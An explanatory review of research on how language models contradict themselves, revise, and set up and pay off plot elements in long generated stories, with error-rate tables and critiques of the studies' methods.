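A story contradicts itself when a later passage conflicts with an earlier one and nothing in the story explains the difference. For example, the second paragraph might say that Ines learned to solder from her sister, and forty paragraphs later Ines might mention that she was an only child.

A revision changes how the reader understands the earlier sentence while keeping the story consistent. For example, Ines might admit that she invented the sister because she was ashamed of having grown up alone.

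A model changes course when the likely ending shifts before the story reaches it. For example, Ines might lose her job for good in 70 per cent of continuations from paragraph 10, but in only 20 per cent from paragraph 12. The finished story doesn't contradict itself, so a reader can't see that anything changed. Resampling can detect the shift, but a dip in a probe's accuracy, like the one Dong and colleagues found midway through a sentence, isn't enough to show that the likely ending changed.

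A change of course bears most directly on when an ending becomes fixed, but it can be hard to separate from the other two. A model that has given Ines a sister might accidentally call her an "only child", then explain the slip a page later by revealing that she invented the sister. In the finished text, this repair looks just like a planned twist. To tell them apart, a researcher could resample the story from just before the words "only child". If most continuations reveal that Ines invented her sister, the twist was already likely. If the lie appears only in continuations that contain the slip, it was probably a repair.

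### Why a model can't take back a word

A model writing a story straight through can't revise earlier text, because the software only appends tokens. If chapter nine establishes that Ines has no sister, the model can't go back and cut the sister from chapter one, as a novelist could.

Random errors stay in the text once the model has written them. Suppose a model could get an established fact wrong at 50 points in a story, and has a 99 per cent chance of getting it right at each one. About 40 per cent of such stories will contain at least one error. These errors don't show that the fact was unsettled, because the model gave the correct version a 99 per cent probability at each point.

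Models can still revise what they have written. A later passage can correct an earlier one, for example when a narrator admits to having misremembered something. A reasoning model can draft a plot in its reasoning trace, reject it and write a different one as its answer. A program can also prompt the model for edits and replace the old passages, so that the model receives the revised text from then on.

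### How often models contradict themselves

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 prompts based on existing collections of stories and writing requests. Each prompt asked for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. About 750 gave only a minimal plot idea. The others asked the model to continue an opening, expand an outline, or fill in the story between a given beginning and ending.

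The OpenAI model o4-mini then searched each story for errors. It extracted passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each contradiction. It sorted the errors into 19 subtypes in five categories: factual detail, timeline and plot, characterisation, world-building, and narrative style. In one story, a man's eyes are described as blue and then, eleven paragraphs later, as emerald.

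Longer stories offer more chances for error, so Li and colleagues report errors per 10,000 words. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were about 9,000 words long and GPT-4o's only about 1,200. The table gives the rates for nine of the models:

| Model | All errors | Factual detail | Timeline and plot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 0.113 | 0.061 | 0.024 |
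| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 0.128 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 0.184 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 0.120 | 0.191 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 0.201 | 0.129 |
| Grok-4 | 0.670 | 0.307 | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.163 | 0.440 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1.079 | 1.050 |

The overall rate is the average of each story's error rate, so one error in an 800-word story counts ten times as much as one in an 8,000-word story. The category rates seem to be total errors divided by total words, which would explain why the five of them don't add up to the overall rate.

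For every model in the table, roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the categorised errors involved either factual detail or timeline and plot. Characterisation errors, such as a character forgetting a friend or losing a skill, were much rarer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

The checker found only 550 of 1,000 errors planted in 200 stories, while two professional web novelists found about 140 each on average. The checker's reports were correct 88 per cent of the time. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the true rates are about 1.6 times those in the table.

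Some of the checker's reports are also doubtful. One narrator says he began hitchhiking "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says he has been doing it for about six years. The checker flags this as a contradiction, but both statements could be true if the story takes place in 1996. In another story, the narrator lives under a ruined opera house and recalls a night when it was full of life, which sounds like an ordinary memory. Li and colleagues present both as examples of errors. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an intentional surprise from a mistake, so it could count the revelation about Ines's invented sister as an error.

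### Length, position and uncertainty

The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length, with a correlation of 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of DeepSeek's stories had no detected errors, so a correlation as high as 0.97 was probably calculated from averages for groups of stories of similar length.

Growth in contradictions proportional to story length is slower than we might expect, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of sentence pairs that could conflict. But checkers may miss more contradictions in longer texts. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had a model judge complete stories of different lengths. The model reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in 20,000-word stories and 9.3 in 100,000-word stories, or about two and a half times as many in five times the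 text.

Li and colleagues say that contradictions cluster between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through a story, but the averages they report are mostly earlier. For six of the seven subtypes they tabulate, the average contradiction comes 34 to 49 per cent of the way through, and the fact it conflicts with comes at 20 to 24 per cent. The seventh subtype, confusion about the narrator's point of view, comes at 12 per cent on average.

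The gap between a fact and the passage that contradicts it is widest for geography, at 31 per cent of the story, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For confusions of point of view, the gap is only about 5 per cent, so most of them conflict with something nearby. If any two points in a story were equally likely to conflict, the average fact would come a third of the way through and the average contradiction two-thirds of the way through. The actual errors come earlier, perhaps because stories introduce many of their facts near the beginning, or because the checker read the later parts less thoroughly. A geographical error halfway through a story, such as a town moving to the wrong side of a river, isn't a sign that the ending changed there.

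Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty predicts errors by measuring the entropy of the next-token probabilities in two Qwen3 models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, entropy averaged 1.07 bits over the whole text and 1.28 bits in passages with errors, which is 19 per cent higher. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 1.14 and 1.28 bits, a difference of 12 per cent. They propose using high entropy as an early warning to trigger a check.

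This shows an association, but there was no test of how many errors such a warning would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. Contradictions also tend to involve names, dates, colours and quantities, which are harder to predict than most words even when they are correct. A fairer test would compare a wrong date with a correctly repeated date, instead of with the whole story.

### What an explicit record changes

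Wan and Chen built a system, NSTAgent, that keeps track of the story outside the text. The model first writes a premise and a chapter outline, which the program then freezes. Before each chapter, the model receives the original request, the outline and a record with three parts:

- the current state of each character, including location, goals, knowledge and possessions
- past events that the outline doesn't mention but that may matter later
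- open promises, such as a clue that the story still has to explain.

The prompt contains no text from earlier chapters, but the model can use tools to read or search them. After writing a chapter, it updates the record.

The main comparison was with a system that used the same outline but replaced the record with a summary, which the model rewrote after every chapter. Both systems wrote 100 stories at each length up to 50,000 words and 50 stories at 100,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged roughly the last 10,000 words of each story, checking them against everything that came before. The table gives the number of contradictions it reported per 10,000 words:

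| Writing model | Target length | With summary | With record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10,000 words | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100,000 words | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The record helped DeepSeek at every length. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it made no significant difference at 10,000 words but helped in longer stories.

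These rates are many times higher than those in *Lost in Stories*, but they don't show that newer models are less consistent. Wan and Chen used a different judge and counted every contradiction it reported. They say the original study's code counts each subtype at most once per story. When they planted contradictions in stories, their judge detected nearly all of them but assigned each one to about four subtypes on average. It also flagged a quarter of the harmless control pairs as the kind of error being tested. The comparison between record and summary is therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

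Rewriting a summary can gradually change a fact. In one of GPT-5.6 Luna's stories, Dr Vale says she was born in 1961. A later summary gives her birth year as "approximately 1963", and near the end her birth date is 6 February 1963. With the record, her birth year did not change after she stated it.

The record can also preserve a mistake. In another story, Bishop Armitage becomes Bishop Haldane after a few chapters. The model entered the new name in the record, and the later chapters used it. The model could have used its tools to check the first chapter, but GPT-5.6 Luna almost never searched earlier text.

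Wan and Chen also tested the system with parts removed, using DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories. The full system produced 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. This rose to 9.4 without the record and 9.8 without the tools for reading, searching and correcting earlier chapters. Access to the exact earlier wording therefore mattered at least as much as the record. In ordinary generation, the model has similar access through attention. A miner's broken leg can stay broken for 5,000 words because the model keeps retrieving the injury from the text, even if it was just one of several possibilities until the model wrote it.

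Models usually can't delete what they have written, but NSTAgent also gave them a correction tool that could replace up to three passages per chapter, to fix errors but not to improve style. They used it between 0.1 and 2.3 times per story, though the longest stories had 40 chapters. Most of the gain in consistency must therefore have come from writing new chapters with better information, not from repairing old ones.

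### Contradictions in stories with a known ending

In Wan and Chen's experiments, the whole plot, including its resolution, was outlined before the first chapter was written, but the stories still contained many contradictions. So a model can write towards an ending already in its prompt and still get birth dates and names wrong.

*Lost in Stories* provides similar evidence from roughly 400 prompts that specified both a beginning and an ending. Most models had lower error rates on these prompts than when they received only a minimal plot idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had 0.40 errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.67 for a minimal idea. GPT-5 was an exception. Its rate of 0.19 was its highest for any of the four kinds of task. Knowing the ending may help, but these prompts also supply more of the story's other facts, so we can't tell which reduced the errors.

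When a story gives Ines a sister and later describes her past without one, the model has failed to retrieve or stay consistent with the earlier sentence. It may still have strongly favoured an ending in which Ines keeps her job.

A contradiction about the outcome itself would be more informative. Suppose a story opens with "That was the winter Ines lost her job for good" and ends with her still employed. Stating the outcome in the first sentence didn't fix it. Resampling from just after that sentence would show whether the contradiction was a rare accident or the opening had little influence on the ending.

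### Do models pay off what they set up?

A payoff late in a story doesn't show that the model was already likely to produce that outcome when it wrote the setup. For example, a model could put a pistol on the wall in the first scene as decoration, then have it go off in the last scene because the pistol is already in the text.

In *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 629 setups and payoffs from human-written summaries of 148 books. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, for example, one of Sir Henry's boots goes missing, and the reader later learns that the thief used it to teach the hound Sir Henry's scent. The median distance between setup and payoff was 13 sentences.

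In the first experiment, a model read each summary up to just before the payoff and wrote the next sentence. Another model scored the sentence 1 if it implied the original payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the payoff. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.57 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.66. With an explicit record of each setup, the event that should trigger its payoff, and the payoff, they averaged 0.91 and 0.94.

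The improvement isn't surprising, because the record contains the payoff the model has to write. The lower scores don't show that the models ignored the setups, because a sentence that gave a different but sensible reason for the theft of the boot could have scored only 0.5.

In the second experiment, the model read a summary one sentence at a time and had to decide when the payoff had occurred. GPT-4.1-mini was right to within three sentences in 58 per cent of cases with a prompt that listed the unresolved setups, and in 70 per cent with the full record. Most of its errors came from reporting a payoff too early, which it did in 235 cases with the prompt and 166 with the record.

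People wrote the setups in both experiments, so neither tested what a model favours when it writes its own. The closest evidence about models' own setups comes from Wan and Chen's counts of abandoned plot elements, such as a mystery that the story raises and never mentions again. In DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories, removing the record raised the rate from 0.53 to 0.84 per 10,000 words. In GPT-5.6 Luna's 100,000-word stories, the rates with the record and with the summary were almost identical (1.90 and 1.94). The record still listed an average of nearly nine open promises when those stories ended, so a model can leave promises unresolved even when it has a written list of them.

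Resampling a story from just before and just after a pistol appears could show whether the pistol made a shooting likely or the shooting was likely already. If someone is shot in 10 per cent of the continuations from before the pistol appears and 80 per cent of those from after, the pistol made the shooting likely. If the share was already 80 per cent beforehand, the model may have introduced the pistol to prepare for the shooting, but showing that would require an intervention on the hidden states.

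### Revision in a reasoning trace

A model can revise a story most easily in its reasoning trace, because the final text can leave out anything it rejected, but models seem to do this rarely. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the steps in the traces of three reasoning models. On maths problems, the models often checked their answers or backtracked from a failed approach, and this helped. On writing tasks, they mostly set subgoals and rarely checked or backtracked.

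Reasoning also improved writing much less than it improved maths. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 78.2 on a writing benchmark without reasoning and 79.1 with it, while its score on a set of competition maths problems rose from 24.6 to 73.9. The two scales aren't equivalent, since a language model graded the writing, but the contrast fits the finding that these models used their reasoning traces more to plan the writing than to reconsider it.

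Training can change this. Liu and colleagues had one model write a draft and another criticise it. The first model then presented the criticism as its own reflection and revised the draft. They kept only the revisions that improved the score. After Qwen3-8B was trained on 3,000 of these examples and then with reinforcement learning, its writing score rose from 71.8 to 83.8. A version trained on more conventional examples before reinforcement learning reached 80.2.

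The prompts used to create these examples encouraged phrases such as "Wait, I found that...". After this kind of training, such a phrase in a trace may be partly a learned habit, so it is weak evidence that the model changed the story. The reward checked whether the final answer carried out the planned revision. But it measured whether the revision was useful, regardless of what it changed, so removing a repeated sentence could score as high as replacing the culprit.

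As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often a character or ending changes between a reasoning draft and the final story. With models that show their full traces, researchers could label the animal, culprit or ending in the draft and the story, then count the differences. Frequent changes would mean that an outcome named early in the trace was not yet fixed.

There also seems to be no study that tracks both hidden states and revisions in the same stories. Such a study could show, for example, whether a probe still predicts a fox after the model has replaced the fox with an owl in its reasoning trace.
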